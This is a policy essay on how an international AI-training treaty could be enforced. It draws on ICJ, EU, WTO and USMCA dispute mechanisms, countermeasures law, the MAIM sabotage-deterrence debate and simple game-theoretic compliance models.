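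How the judges dealt with missing evidence is relevant to any case about a secret data centre. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) had collected testimony for years and gave both sides forty witness statements and nine analytical reports. The judges gave considerable weight to the statements and to six of the reports, according to *ICJ*, the IIMM's page on the case. A lone government would have struggled to produce such a record. *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), by the law firm Akin, explains that the Court allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" where Myanmar controlled the information or had kept investigators out. If a government barred inspectors from a data centre, judges could therefore count that refusal against it.

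But the judges disagreed about what they could infer from the evidence. The Court found genocide by only nine votes to six, and the dissenters thought the majority had not ruled out other reasonable explanations. The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges this grave. It might require somewhat less in a dispute over a compute threshold, but the evidence would be more technical, and the accused state could offer innocent explanations for a busy data centre more easily than Myanmar could for burned villages.

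A week after the judgment, Myanmar's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, said his government would not comply with the parts it considered inappropriate (The Straits Times' *Myanmar will not comply with ‘inappropriate’ parts of genocide ruling*). The ICJ cannot enforce its rulings, though a winning state can turn to the UN Security Council. According to Head Topics' *Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing says junta will not fully comply*, the Council is expected to discuss Myanmar in private on 7 December, at Britain's request, and China or Russia could block any action. The penalties so far have come from Britain acting alone, which sanctioned five senior officers and announced plans to restrict supplies of aviation fuel.

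In a case about AI, the losing state might hold a veto on the Security Council. When Nicaragua asked the Council in 1986 to call for compliance with its ICJ judgment against the United States, the United States vetoed the resolution. An ICJ judgment against the United States or China could still influence allies, companies and domestic opponents, and give other states a firmer basis for sanctions. But it seems unlikely to be carried out against the will of the government concerned.

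### EU members suing each other

The EU's system for cases between member states removes several of these obstacles, because jurisdiction is compulsory and the Court of Justice can impose fines. Member states still rarely use it.

Under Article 259 TFEU, a state that wants to sue another must first take the matter to the Commission, which hears both sides, orally and in writing, and gives a reasoned opinion. If the Commission has not given its opinion within three months, the state may go to the Court anyway. This step gives the Commission a chance to take over the case or help the two governments settle.

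Maastricht University's *“Member State v Member State” and other peculiarities of EU Law* counts eight cases up to June 2019, of which five had reached a judgment, two had ended in withdrawal and one was pending. The Court decided the pending case in January 2020. That makes six judgments in the 62 years after the EU's forerunner started work in 1958:

| Year | Case | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
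| 1979 | France v United Kingdom | Fishing rules | UK in breach |
| 2000 | Belgium v Spain | Bottling of Rioja wine | Claim dismissed |
| 2006 | Spain v United Kingdom | Votes for Gibraltar's residents | Claim dismissed |
| 2012 | Hungary v Slovakia | Refusal to admit Hungary's president | Claim dismissed |
| 2019 | Austria v Germany | Road charge | Germany in breach |
| 2020 | Slovenia v Croatia | Sea border | No jurisdiction |

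Between 2002 and 2018 the Court ruled on 1,418 infringement cases brought by the Commission and two brought by member states. The Commission won 91% of its cases. Member states won two of their six, a total that includes cases from outside those years.

Part of that gap comes from which cases each side brings. A former head of the Commission's legal service acknowledged in 1981 that the Commission picks cases it is likely to win, according to *What Happened to Centralised Enforcement?*. States tend to sue over the remaining disputes, which the Commission considers weak or too political. They are sometimes right to do so. The Commission had opened a case against Germany's road charge, which in effect fell only on foreign drivers, but dropped it in 2017 after Germany made changes. Austria sued that autumn and won. This is a good argument for letting states sue even where a body like the Commission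 exists, since that body can settle for too little.

States rarely sue each other, partly because doing so can damage diplomatic relations. A government that sues a neighbour publicly accuses a state whose vote it may soon need. Governments also fear counter-claims. When Croatia sued Serbia for genocide at the ICJ, Serbia filed a counter-claim, and the Court eventually dismissed both claims. Few governments have a clean enough record to welcome such a contest. In the EU, a government can instead complain to the Commission and let it bring the case.

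The WTO record suggests that this last reason matters a lot. The WTO has no guardian to bring cases, and even close partners such as the United States and Canada sue each other regularly. The United States and China have brought dozens of cases against each other. Close partners and rivals both seem willing to sue when their exporters are losing money and nobody else will sue on their behalf. It's less clear that governments would sue over a diffuse risk from AI, since no industry is pressing them to act on it.

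A state that sues also decides when to stop. In February 2021 the Czech Republic took Poland to court over the Turów lignite mine near their border. In May the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to stop mining until the judgment. Poland refused, and in September the vice-president imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. The governments settled in February 2022, the Czech Republic withdrew the case, and the Court never decided whether Poland had broken EU law. The environmental law group ClientEarth objected that a settlement may leave the breach unaddressed when states act to protect their own interests, and that suits between states can't replace infringement proceedings.

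Poland never paid the penalty voluntarily, so the Commission deducted €68.5 million from the EU money due to Poland. Poland spent years contesting the deductions. In July 2025 an adviser to the Court, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, argued that the settlement had cancelled the penalty retroactively (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-554/24 P* (2025)). The Court disagreed in January 2026 and upheld the deductions, as Agence Europe's *Turów mine* reports. If the Court had followed her opinion, a state could have defied such an order for months and then cancelled the penalty by settling late.

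Even this order was controversial. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, accepts that the orders were binding but argues that a single judge should not have made them when the Court was hearing a dispute between states. An AI treaty that provided for very fast orders would face the same objection, from governments with more at stake than a lignite mine.

Settlements between states would be a bigger problem for AI than for local disputes. Two neighbours can reasonably settle a dispute about groundwater, because they live with the result. If the United States dropped a complaint about a forbidden Chinese training run in return for lower tariffs, everyone else would still bear the risk. A treaty could address this by letting any other party take over a case that the original plaintiff withdraws.

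### The World Trade Organization

WTO dispute settlement is probably the most developed system for enforcing a treaty through cases between states, and both the United States and China have accepted it. A state takes on the court's jurisdiction when it joins, and no separate consent is necessary. The steps follow a timetable, although real cases often overrun it:

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
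|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments try to settle | 60 days |
| Panel | Usually three experts hear the case and report | 6 months, at most 9 |
| Appeal | A standing Appellate Body reviews points of law | 60 days, at most 90 |
| Adoption | The report becomes binding unless every member opposes it | 60 days, or 30 after an appeal |
| Compliance | The losing state changes its measure | Normally up to 15 months |
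| Retaliation | The winner may withdraw trade benefits | 30 days, longer if the amount is disputed |

Members adopt reports by *reverse consensus*, under which a decision takes effect unless every member opposes it. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a report needed the consent of all members, so the loser could block it. Now the winner would also have to oppose the report, so adoption is practically automatic. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and to authorising retaliation. This lets the complaining state, rather than a supranational body, move the case forward without the other side blocking it.

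If the losing state does not comply by the deadline, the two sides can negotiate compensation. If they cannot agree, the winner may ask to suspend trade benefits that it owes the loser, for example by raising tariffs on its goods. This retaliation may not exceed the harm that the breach is causing. Remedies usually do not cover harm done before the deadline, so a government can break the rules for three years, lose the case and owe nothing if it changes its policy in time.

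Most estimates put compliance with adverse rulings between 80% and 90%, often after delays, and states seldom resort to retaliation. Great powers comply too. In 2012, the United States, the EU and Japan complained about China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs. China lost in 2014 and removed its quotas at the beginning of 2015. The case succeeded, but it took almost three years, and by then other countries had begun to develop their own supplies. In the largest cases, the system has sometimes done little more than record violations. The United States filed a complaint against the EU over subsidies for Airbus in October 2004, and the EU filed one about Boeing the same day. Each side eventually won the right to impose billions of dollars in tariffs on the other, and in 2021 they agreed to a truce.

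The high compliance rate doesn't transfer easily to AI. A trade measure that breaks the rules usually benefits one industry at the expense of others in the same country, and the government can repeal it without endangering itself. Each country also expects to bring some cases and defend others, so it gains from keeping the system going. If an AI treaty produced only one or two serious disputes in a decade, neither side would have much reason to accept losing a case so that it could win a later one.

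The WTO's reverse consensus rule covered panels, reports and retaliation, but appointing a member of the Appellate Body still required an ordinary consensus, so any one state could block it. The United States blocked new appointments, accusing the body of exceeding its powers and missing its deadlines. By December 2019 only one of its seven members was left, and it needed three to hear a case.

Panels continued to hear cases, but a losing state could now prevent a report from being adopted by appealing to a body that was unable to sit. In September 2020 a panel found that US tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed the following month, and the ruling has had no legal effect. Other governments, including India and Indonesia, have also blocked rulings this way. New complaints fell from almost forty in 2018 to ten or fewer in each year from 2020 to 2024. The pandemic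 may have contributed to the early part of the drop, but it hardly explains all of it.

In 2020, some members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they agree to let arbitrators hear appeals in disputes with each other. The EU, China, Japan, Canada, Brazil and the United Kingdom have joined, but the United States and India have not. By mid-2025 it had produced two awards, one of them in a case that the EU brought against China over patent lawsuits and largely won on appeal. Notably, China had accepted binding appeals. But the arrangement only helps among states that are willing to be judged, and a similar one for an AI agreement would not work without the United States.

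Anyone drafting an AI treaty should look for any step that still needs everyone's agreement, because a government that wants to disable the system will find it. Judges' terms could continue until their successors arrive, or an outside official could fill vacancies after a set period. Under either rule, a government could still ignore the ruling, but it would have to do so openly.

The United States has also resisted WTO review of its controls on exports of advanced chips. When China requested consultations over the controls in December 2022, the United States replied that they were matters of national security, which the WTO was not the right place to settle. WTO agreements contain security exceptions. A similar exception in an AI treaty would leave little for a court to decide, since the US and Chinese governments both regard advanced AI itself as a matter of national security.

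### Antigua's winnings

A small country can win a case and gain little from it. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with about 100,000 inhabitants, complained to the World Trade Organization that US laws against online betting shut out its gambling companies, even though the United States had promised to open that market. It won in 2005, but in 2007 a second panel found that the United States had still not complied.

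Antigua then asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and the arbitrators allowed $21 million. Even that amount was hard to use, because a tariff on American goods would have raised prices for Antiguans, who import much of what they buy, and few people in the United States would have noticed. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua retaliate in a different area, by suspending the protection of American copyrights, patents and trademarks, so in principle it could have sold Hollywood films without paying the studios.

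WTO members formally authorised Antigua's plan in January 2013, almost ten years after the complaint, but Antigua did not carry it out. The United States had warned that the plan would deter foreign investors, and Antigua, a small economy that depends largely on American tourists, had good reason to take the warning seriously. The United States kept its gambling laws and began withdrawing its original promise, negotiating compensation for the withdrawal with larger trading partners, including the EU.

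This is a problem for the idea that a neutral third country could police an AI agreement. The Gambia could probably win a case against the United States if a treaty let it sue, but it could not make the United States comply. The WTO's formula would add to the problem, because it limits retaliation to the plaintiff's own losses, and a state that sues on everyone's behalf may have none that an arbitrator could measure. An AI treaty with open standing would need penalties based on the seriousness of the breach, and other parties would have to help impose them. Mexico proposed a similar arrangement to the WTO in 2002, under which a country unable to use its right to retaliate could transfer it to another, but members never adopted it.

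### The labour mechanism for single workplaces

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) contains a quicker and narrower procedure, the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism. It lets one government act against a single factory or mine in another country if that site denies its workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. This is an interesting model for AI because a suspected breach would also take place at a particular site, usually owned by a company.

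On 13 May 2026 a Mexican miners' union petitioned the US government over Newmont's Peñasquito mine, which it accused of dismissing people for union activity. According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *United States Seeks Mexico’s Review of Alleged Denial of Workers’ Rights* (2026), a US committee has 30 days to examine such a petition. The committee found the evidence credible, and the United States asked Mexico for a review. Mexico then had 10 days to agree to one and 45 days from the request to finish it. The United States also immediately suspended the final settlement of customs accounts for goods from the mine, so importers could not be sure what they would owe. If the governments disagree about the result, a panel can decide. If the violation continues, the United States can penalise goods from that facility without penalising Mexico's other exports.

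Counts of the cases differ. The US trade office had recorded 51 by 28 October 2026, including 14 that year, according to Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026), so the total at the end of 2025 would have been 37. El Economista's *EU ha admitido 18.4% de las denuncias de trabajadores* (2026) counted 48 by then, two of them involving Canada. On either count, there have been around fifty cases in about five years, and only five or six have gone to a panel. Most ended with an agreement or a plan to repair the violation. El Economista also found that the US government had taken up only 18.4% of some 250 complaints.

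These are good results by the standards of interstate litigation, and the design helps explain them. The petition comes from people who work at the site and know what happened there. The penalty falls on the company that can fix the problem, and it starts to harm the company before there is a verdict. A dispute about one mine is also small enough for the governments to settle without much embarrassment.

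The United States also gave Mexico $180 million in technical assistance for the agreement's labour chapter that paid for union registers and strengthened the new conciliation system, according to Expansión's *Además del Mundial, México enfrenta una prueba laboral clave en el T-MEC* (2026). The Trump administration cancelled the programmes in 2025. Rapid review by the host government requires capable inspectors and courts, and most countries do not yet have the equivalent for AI.

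The mechanism is much slower when a government contests the case. The first panel concerned the San Martín mine. Unions filed their petition in May 2023, and the panel ruled more than eleven months later, in April 2024. It decided for Mexico on jurisdiction, without ruling directly on whether the mine had violated workers' rights. One dispute was whether the mine was a "covered facility", meaning that its products were traded between the countries or competed with traded goods. Mondaq's *Mexico Prevails In First USMCA RRM Panel Decision* recounts that the United States could show what the mine's owner sold but not what came from this mine. A filing from the company supplied the missing proof.

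A treaty on data centres should avoid that problem by defining a covered facility by a physical feature, such as its number of advanced chips or its power supply, whether or not the site sells anything abroad. A training run could still be spread over several buildings, each of which could look lawful on its own, so the treaty could let a complaint name a group of connected facilities.

Speed is a bigger difficulty. Checking a petition takes 30 days and reviewing the site takes another 45, but a developer with enough chips would need far less than 75 days for a forbidden run. The deadlines would have to shrink to days, or the host government would have to halt large workloads at the site as soon as it received a credible complaint. An immediate halt would be expensive for an honest company, and a rival government would be tempted to ask for one, so there would have to be some penalty for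 unfounded requests.

The mechanism also depends on Mexican companies' need to sell to the United States. A data centre that serves the Chinese state has no US customs account to suspend. A treaty also could not rely on petitions from people inside the data centre, because they would risk prison.

All the cases so far have been against Mexico, largely by design. A complaint against a workplace in the United States or Canada can go ahead only after that country's own labour authorities have ruled and internal review is complete, according to Infobae's *México, el único “acusado” del T-MEC* (2026). The negotiators were worried about competition from Mexico's low wages and employer-friendly unions. Mexico's car industry wants the right to file complaints in the other two countries (Opportimes' *Industrial policy in the USMCA includes the MLRR*), and the Mexican government raised the matter in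 the 2026 review of the agreement.

China would certainly refuse a one-sided arrangement, and the United States has so far agreed to this one only on terms that protect its own workplaces. The arrangement may better suit countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which host large data centres and depend on imported chips. Like Mexico, they have something to lose if a supplier takes action against a single site, and they might accept quick reviews in exchange for reliable chip deliveries.

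## Countermeasures and sanctions by individual states

Britain did not need a court's permission or other governments' votes to sanction Myanmar's officers after the genocide judgment. Lawyers call this *self-help*. A state decides for itself that another has broken a rule and responds with its own means. International law permits much of this, short of force. Self-help can begin within hours, much sooner than any court could act.

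### Retorsion, countermeasures and suspending the treaty

Acts of *retorsion* are unfriendly but break no obligation, so a state can use them for any reason. It can recall its ambassador, end voluntary aid or refuse to sell goods that it never promised to sell. Many economic sanctions are retorsion, but whether a particular sanction qualifies depends on what the two states have promised each other. An import ban that is lawful for one country can violate a treaty for another that has a free-trade agreement with the target.

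A countermeasure breaks an international obligation, and only the other state's earlier breach excuses it. For example, a government might respond to a breach by barring the other state's airline from airports where it has a treaty right to land.

The injured state can also stop applying the treaty that the other side broke. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a *material breach*, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Training a model far above an agreed compute threshold would almost certainly qualify. If the treaty has only two parties, the other one may suspend or end it. If it has more, the other parties may do either by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state that broke it. Any other party may also suspend the treaty for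 itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as breaching an arms limit could. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it regards many of the convention's provisions as binding customary law.

A state that wants to suspend the agreement must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. A government facing a breakout would no doubt claim special urgency to avoid the wait.

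### The limits on countermeasures

The standard rules on countermeasures are the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) explains that a countermeasure should induce the other state to comply, not punish it, and most of the conditions on using one follow from that aim.

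A state may take countermeasures only in response to an actual breach, and only against the state responsible. A state that acts on a mistaken belief, however honest, may itself be in breach. Before acting, a state must demand compliance, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement when it has to act quickly to preserve its rights, for instance by freezing bank accounts before the other state can empty them. As far as possible, it should choose reversible measures, and it must lift them once the other state complies. Countermeasures may never involve the threat or use of force, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the inviolability of diplomats.

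The response must also be *proportionate*, which means commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. This can only be judged approximately. In a case arbitrated in 1978, the United States had suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles because France refused to let Pan Am change to a different aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The suspension was somewhat harsher than the French measure, but the arbitrators accepted it because the principle mattered to American aviation agreements with many other countries. The ICJ was stricter in 1997. It found Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river, even though Hungary was in breach for abandoning a joint dam project.

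Because the gravity of the breach counts, this test suits AI better than the WTO's cap on retaliation.

A state must also suspend its countermeasures if the breach has ceased and a court that can bind both sides is hearing the dispute. A state that finished a forbidden training run in twelve days could exploit this rule by taking the case to court itself. It could argue that the breach was over and that other states had to suspend their countermeasures until the judgment, which might take years. The court could order interim measures, and other states could resume countermeasures if the state ignored that order. But an AI treaty could prevent this more simply by banning possession of such a model as well as its training, so that the breach would last until the state deleted the model.

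### Help from states that are not injured

Only an *injured* state has a clear right to take countermeasures. If a state breaches a treaty limiting AI development, every other party may count as injured, as under a disarmament treaty. If judges instead treated the treaty like the Genocide Convention, any party could sue, but it is unsettled whether an uninjured party could also take countermeasures.

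A draft of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility would have allowed states not directly injured by a breach to take countermeasures. Several governments objected, and others feared that powerful states would abuse the right, so the International Law Commission settled for a clause that preserves a right to "lawful measures" without defining them. The Commission considered precedents but found them too few, and from too few countries, to establish a rule. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, for example, the United States and other Western countries suspended the landing rights of the Polish and Soviet airlines, disregarding the procedures in their aviation treaties. During the Kosovo crisis of 1998, Britain at first meant to give Yugoslavia a year's notice before ending its flights, as their agreement required, but then ended them at once on "moral and political grounds".

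The debate has since moved to cyberattacks. In May 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, supported letting other states take countermeasures to help a victim, but France's armed forces ministry rejected the idea four months later. Delerue (2025) examines whether such statements are changing the law in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024), from the London think tank Chatham House, holds that uninjured states may not take countermeasures themselves but may help the injured state carry out its own. *Proxy Countermeasures in International Law*, on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, likewise finds no present basis for countermeasures on another state's behalf. Any state may still use retorsion. An AI treaty could avoid the dispute by stating that a breach injures every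 party.

### Responding to a breach of a compute threshold

Suppose ten states have agreed not to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. State A secretly trains one with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about twelve days on 100,000 chips, and state B finds out.

B's most obvious response is to stop observing the limit too. If the limit exists only to preserve the balance of power, this makes some sense, because B catches up and the expectation of that response may deter A from breaking the limit in the first place. But if the limit exists because such models could endanger everyone, B's run adds to the danger. If each run carried a 1% risk of a worldwide accident, two runs would carry about 2%, and the eight states that had kept their promises would bear that risk too. They would also have more reason to drop the limit.

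If state A breaches a ten-party agreement limiting AI development and state B responds by exceeding the limit too, treating B's response as a countermeasure excuses it only towards A. B would still wrong the other eight parties, to which it made the same promise. B has a better case under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, since it can argue that A's breach has changed every party's position. The International Law Commission saw a similar problem with human rights treaties, where answering abuse with abuse would be unlikely to induce the other state to comply.

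B could withhold something smaller under the same treaty, such as data or access for A's inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes a roughly similar dispute over New START, the treaty limiting Russian and US long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. Both said they would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, so the dispute did not immediately lead to more warheads, but each side found it harder to check the other's numbers. B might lose more from such an exchange, because data centres are harder to assess from outside than missile silos.

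A penalty that doesn't add to the danger therefore has to come from another field. The law allows this, although the Commission notes that proportionality is easier to show when the response concerns the same or a closely related obligation.

B could raise tariffs on A's goods. If both states belong to the WTO, this would normally break its rules, and it is unsettled whether A's breach of a different treaty would excuse the tariffs under WTO law. B would probably rely on the WTO's security exceptions, as it would for controls on chip exports. Members of the European Community and several other countries made a similar argument in 1982, when they temporarily banned all Argentine imports after Argentina took control of the Falkland Islands. Other trading nations disputed that the security exception in the trade rules of the time covered the ban. The Europeans also suspended Argentina's rights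 under agreements on textiles and lamb, to which that exception did not apply.

Freezing assets is faster. B could block the accounts of A's government on the day it discovered the run, and release the money once A complied. A's central-bank reserves might be the largest target, but also the most contested, because a foreign state's property normally has immunity. Western governments froze Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the EU, where most of the money is held, refrained from confiscating it. Confiscation would be much harder to defend as a reversible measure. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed instead to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from the profits on the frozen money.

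All these penalties are meant to end when A complies, but B could not be sure that A had deleted every copy of the model. If A expects the penalties to continue regardless, it has less reason to delete anything. The treaty should therefore specify verifiable steps that would end the penalties, such as admitting inspectors and shutting down an agreed number of chips for a year.

### Each state as its own judge

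This example assumes that B knows what A did. In practice, B might have learned of the run from a spy and be unwilling to show its evidence. A would deny the run, call the sanctions a pretext for holding back a competitor, and take countermeasures against what it regarded as B's breach. Both governments might believe they were enforcing the treaty. The dispute over Pan Am ended in a ruling because both sides accepted arbitration. An AI treaty could let B act at once but require it to show its evidence to a panel within, say, thirty days, and to lift the sanctions if the panel was not persuaded.

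A panel would not make countermeasures any fairer to small countries. When governments discussed the draft of the 2001 Articles, Tanzania's delegate called countermeasures a threat to small and weak states. For AI, the difficulty of coercing powerful states matters more. Frozen reserves and many other sanctions did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and China's economy is several times larger than Russia's. Any penalty large enough to outweigh the benefit of a lead in AI for the United States or China would also badly damage the state imposing it.

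### Force and self-defence

Even effective sanctions work slowly, so B might consider destroying the data centre instead. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and A's breach of an AI treaty does not change this. The Security Council may authorise force if it finds a threat to the peace, but the United States or China could veto action against itself, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only from certain votes on peaceful settlement.

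Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Training a model is not an attack, and a rival that fears the model's eventual uses cannot point to one under way. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so sabotage would be a form of self-defence. They concede that building such a system is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, and predict that norms will change as governments grasp the danger. Norms may change, but the argument is weak as an account of current law. Adopting it as a rule would also be dangerous, since any state could justify bombing a laboratory by predicting what its rival would do with the results.

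Whether cyber operations count as force is less clear. Many states judge them by their effects, and an operation that only interrupted a training run might not qualify. It would probably still violate A's rights, but A's breach of an AI treaty could excuse it as a countermeasure, provided that B first demanded compliance, gave the required notice or could plead urgency, and did no permanent damage. Without a treaty limiting training, there would usually be no earlier breach to justify the operation.

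### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence goes much further. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it is complete if the rival could use it to gain overwhelming power or might lose control of it, and that if both sides expect this, neither will attempt such a project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

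Hendrycks and colleagues propose responses that rise from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and, in the extreme, wider hostilities. Governments would make these steps known in advance so that nobody mistook a limited act for the start of a war. They would also build large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The threat is partly a means of enforcing agreements. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," Hendrycks and colleagues write, and they expect the same threat to give states the leverage to demand inspections. At least one draft AI treaty has a clause on protective actions by its parties. The most forceful steps conflict with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which covers threats as well as attacks. However, governments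 have made nuclear threats despite their doubtful legality.

Critics say that MAIM lacks a clear threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threshold is crossed when a rival's AI systems design the next generation without human involvement. David Abecassis objects that this process might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years by most projections, and that transparency would let states set earlier thresholds with wider margins. They add that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

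That comparison is limited because anyone who shuts down a power grid knows that the act is hostile, while a company that hands over more of its research to AI may be doing ordinary business. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observed that more concrete red lines are less closely tied to the danger they are meant to prevent. A compute threshold in a treaty has this weakness too, but the parties would have agreed on the number, so a government that crossed it could not plausibly claim to be surprised by the response.

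A different objection concerns what the threat costs the state that ignores it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model of nuclear deterrence for comparison. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. A first strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds

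V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 910, but with a 90% chance the prize need only be worth about 12. Weapons that survive a first strike make peace attractive by keeping π, the chance of success, low. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no equivalent, because the loser could not retaliate against a winner that dominated it in every domain.

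Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state disables its rival's project beforehand. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Their reply answers the point about second strikes, but Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have raised another difficulty. A state loses its project whether it halts under threat or carries on until someone sabotages it, and if it carries on, it may escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a defiant state also has to spend heavily on protection and reveals its intentions to everyone. They also think the threat would be useful even if it only steered a determined state towards less dangerous methods. These are reasonable points, but they suggest that MAIM could slow a race, not that it would reliably prevent one.

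Sabotage could also start a war. Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the strategy never reaches a stable equilibrium and makes miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that an announced ladder reduces them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, partly agree, since a race without deterrence also raises the risk of escalation. But they point out that deterrence only works if each side believes the other would act, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary.

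How likely governments are to attack is disputed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of a wide range, and suggest that the United States could lower the risk by credibly committing not to use powerful AI against the survival of its rivals. Such promises are hard to make credible when the gain from breaking them could be enormous. They may still help, because a rival that is unsure whether AI will bring dominance needs less reassurance than one that is certain.

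Hidden sites may be the hardest problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that threats of sabotage keep the peace only while states can see and disrupt each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Laboratories would also need enough security to keep criminals from stealing their models, but not so much that a foreign government could no longer see inside. A company or its government seems unlikely to aim for that level on purpose.

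Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, and that inspections will show each government what the other is building. But the threat is most dangerous before inspections exist, when each government still has to guess. It would be safer for states to agree on inspections first, while neither believes that the other is close to a decisive lead.

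## When complying and punishing are worth the cost

The United States and China will each comply with an agreement on AI only while complying looks better than cheating, and each will punish the other's cheating only if it gains more from punishing than it loses. Game theory gives fairly exact conditions for both. The record of existing treaties is a rougher guide, because governments choose which treaties to sign.

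### How an agreement can enforce itself

Suppose two states have agreed to limit AI training. Each gets a payoff of 3 in every period when both comply. A state that cheats gets 5 per period until the other notices. The agreement then collapses, both states race, and each gets 1 per period from then on.

Governments usually value present payoffs more than future ones. The *discount factor*, *d*, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It is lower for leaders who expect to lose office soon or who doubt that the agreement will last.

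Complying forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3 / (1 − d). If the other side needs L periods to notice, a cheater gets 5 in each of the first L periods and 1 in every period after that, or (5 − 4d^L) / (1 − d) in total. Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^L, which means

d^L ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

With d = 0.9, a government would comply only if the other side would detect a violation within six periods, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. The limit is 68 periods for a more patient government with d = 0.99, and three periods for one with d = 0.8.

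The only penalty here is that the other side resumes racing, so the agreement needs no court or fines. But L includes both the time a government takes to notice a violation and the time it takes to respond.

Negotiators can also change the payoffs. If sanctions make collapse worth −1 instead of 1, the ratio falls from 2/4 to 2/6, and at d = 0.9 detection can take up to ten periods. If complying is instead worth 4 rather than 3, the ratio falls to 1/4 and detection can take up to thirteen. In this example, raising the value of complying by one point allows more time for detection than lowering the value of collapse by two.

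Carrying out the threat of collapse hurts both sides. After a breach, each would do better by forgiving the other and going back to 3 per period, and a cheater who expects forgiveness is deterred much less. A punishment that ends after a fixed time may be easier to believe, but it has to last long enough to cancel out what the cheater gained.

### Cheating that wins a decisive lead

This analysis assumes that a state stops gaining from cheating once the other side responds. Suppose instead that four periods of secret training produce a lead worth 10 per period from then on, whatever other states do. At d = 0.9, a state that completes the training does as well as if it received 8.3 in every period, compared with 3 for complying.

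No discount factor makes compliance worthwhile in that case, since the cheater gets 5 before it has the lead and 10 afterwards, both more than the 3 it would get by complying. Patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government puts more weight on the periods when it is ahead. Ordinary agreements hold because the other parties can always punish a cheater in the next period, which they cannot do once the cheater has a decisive lead.

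Whether compliance is the better choice then depends on the chance of stopping the cheater in time. If the other side responds after three periods, before the lead is complete, cheating is worth only 2.1 per period. Compliance is better only if the chance of such a response is at least 85%, or 93% if the lead is worth 20 per period instead of 10.

### Penalties that keep states from joining

Where there is still time to punish violations, a larger penalty may strengthen an agreement, but it may also discourage governments from joining. Even a government that means to comply knows it might be penalized, because inspectors can misread evidence, a rival can exaggerate it, and a company can break the rules without its government's knowledge.

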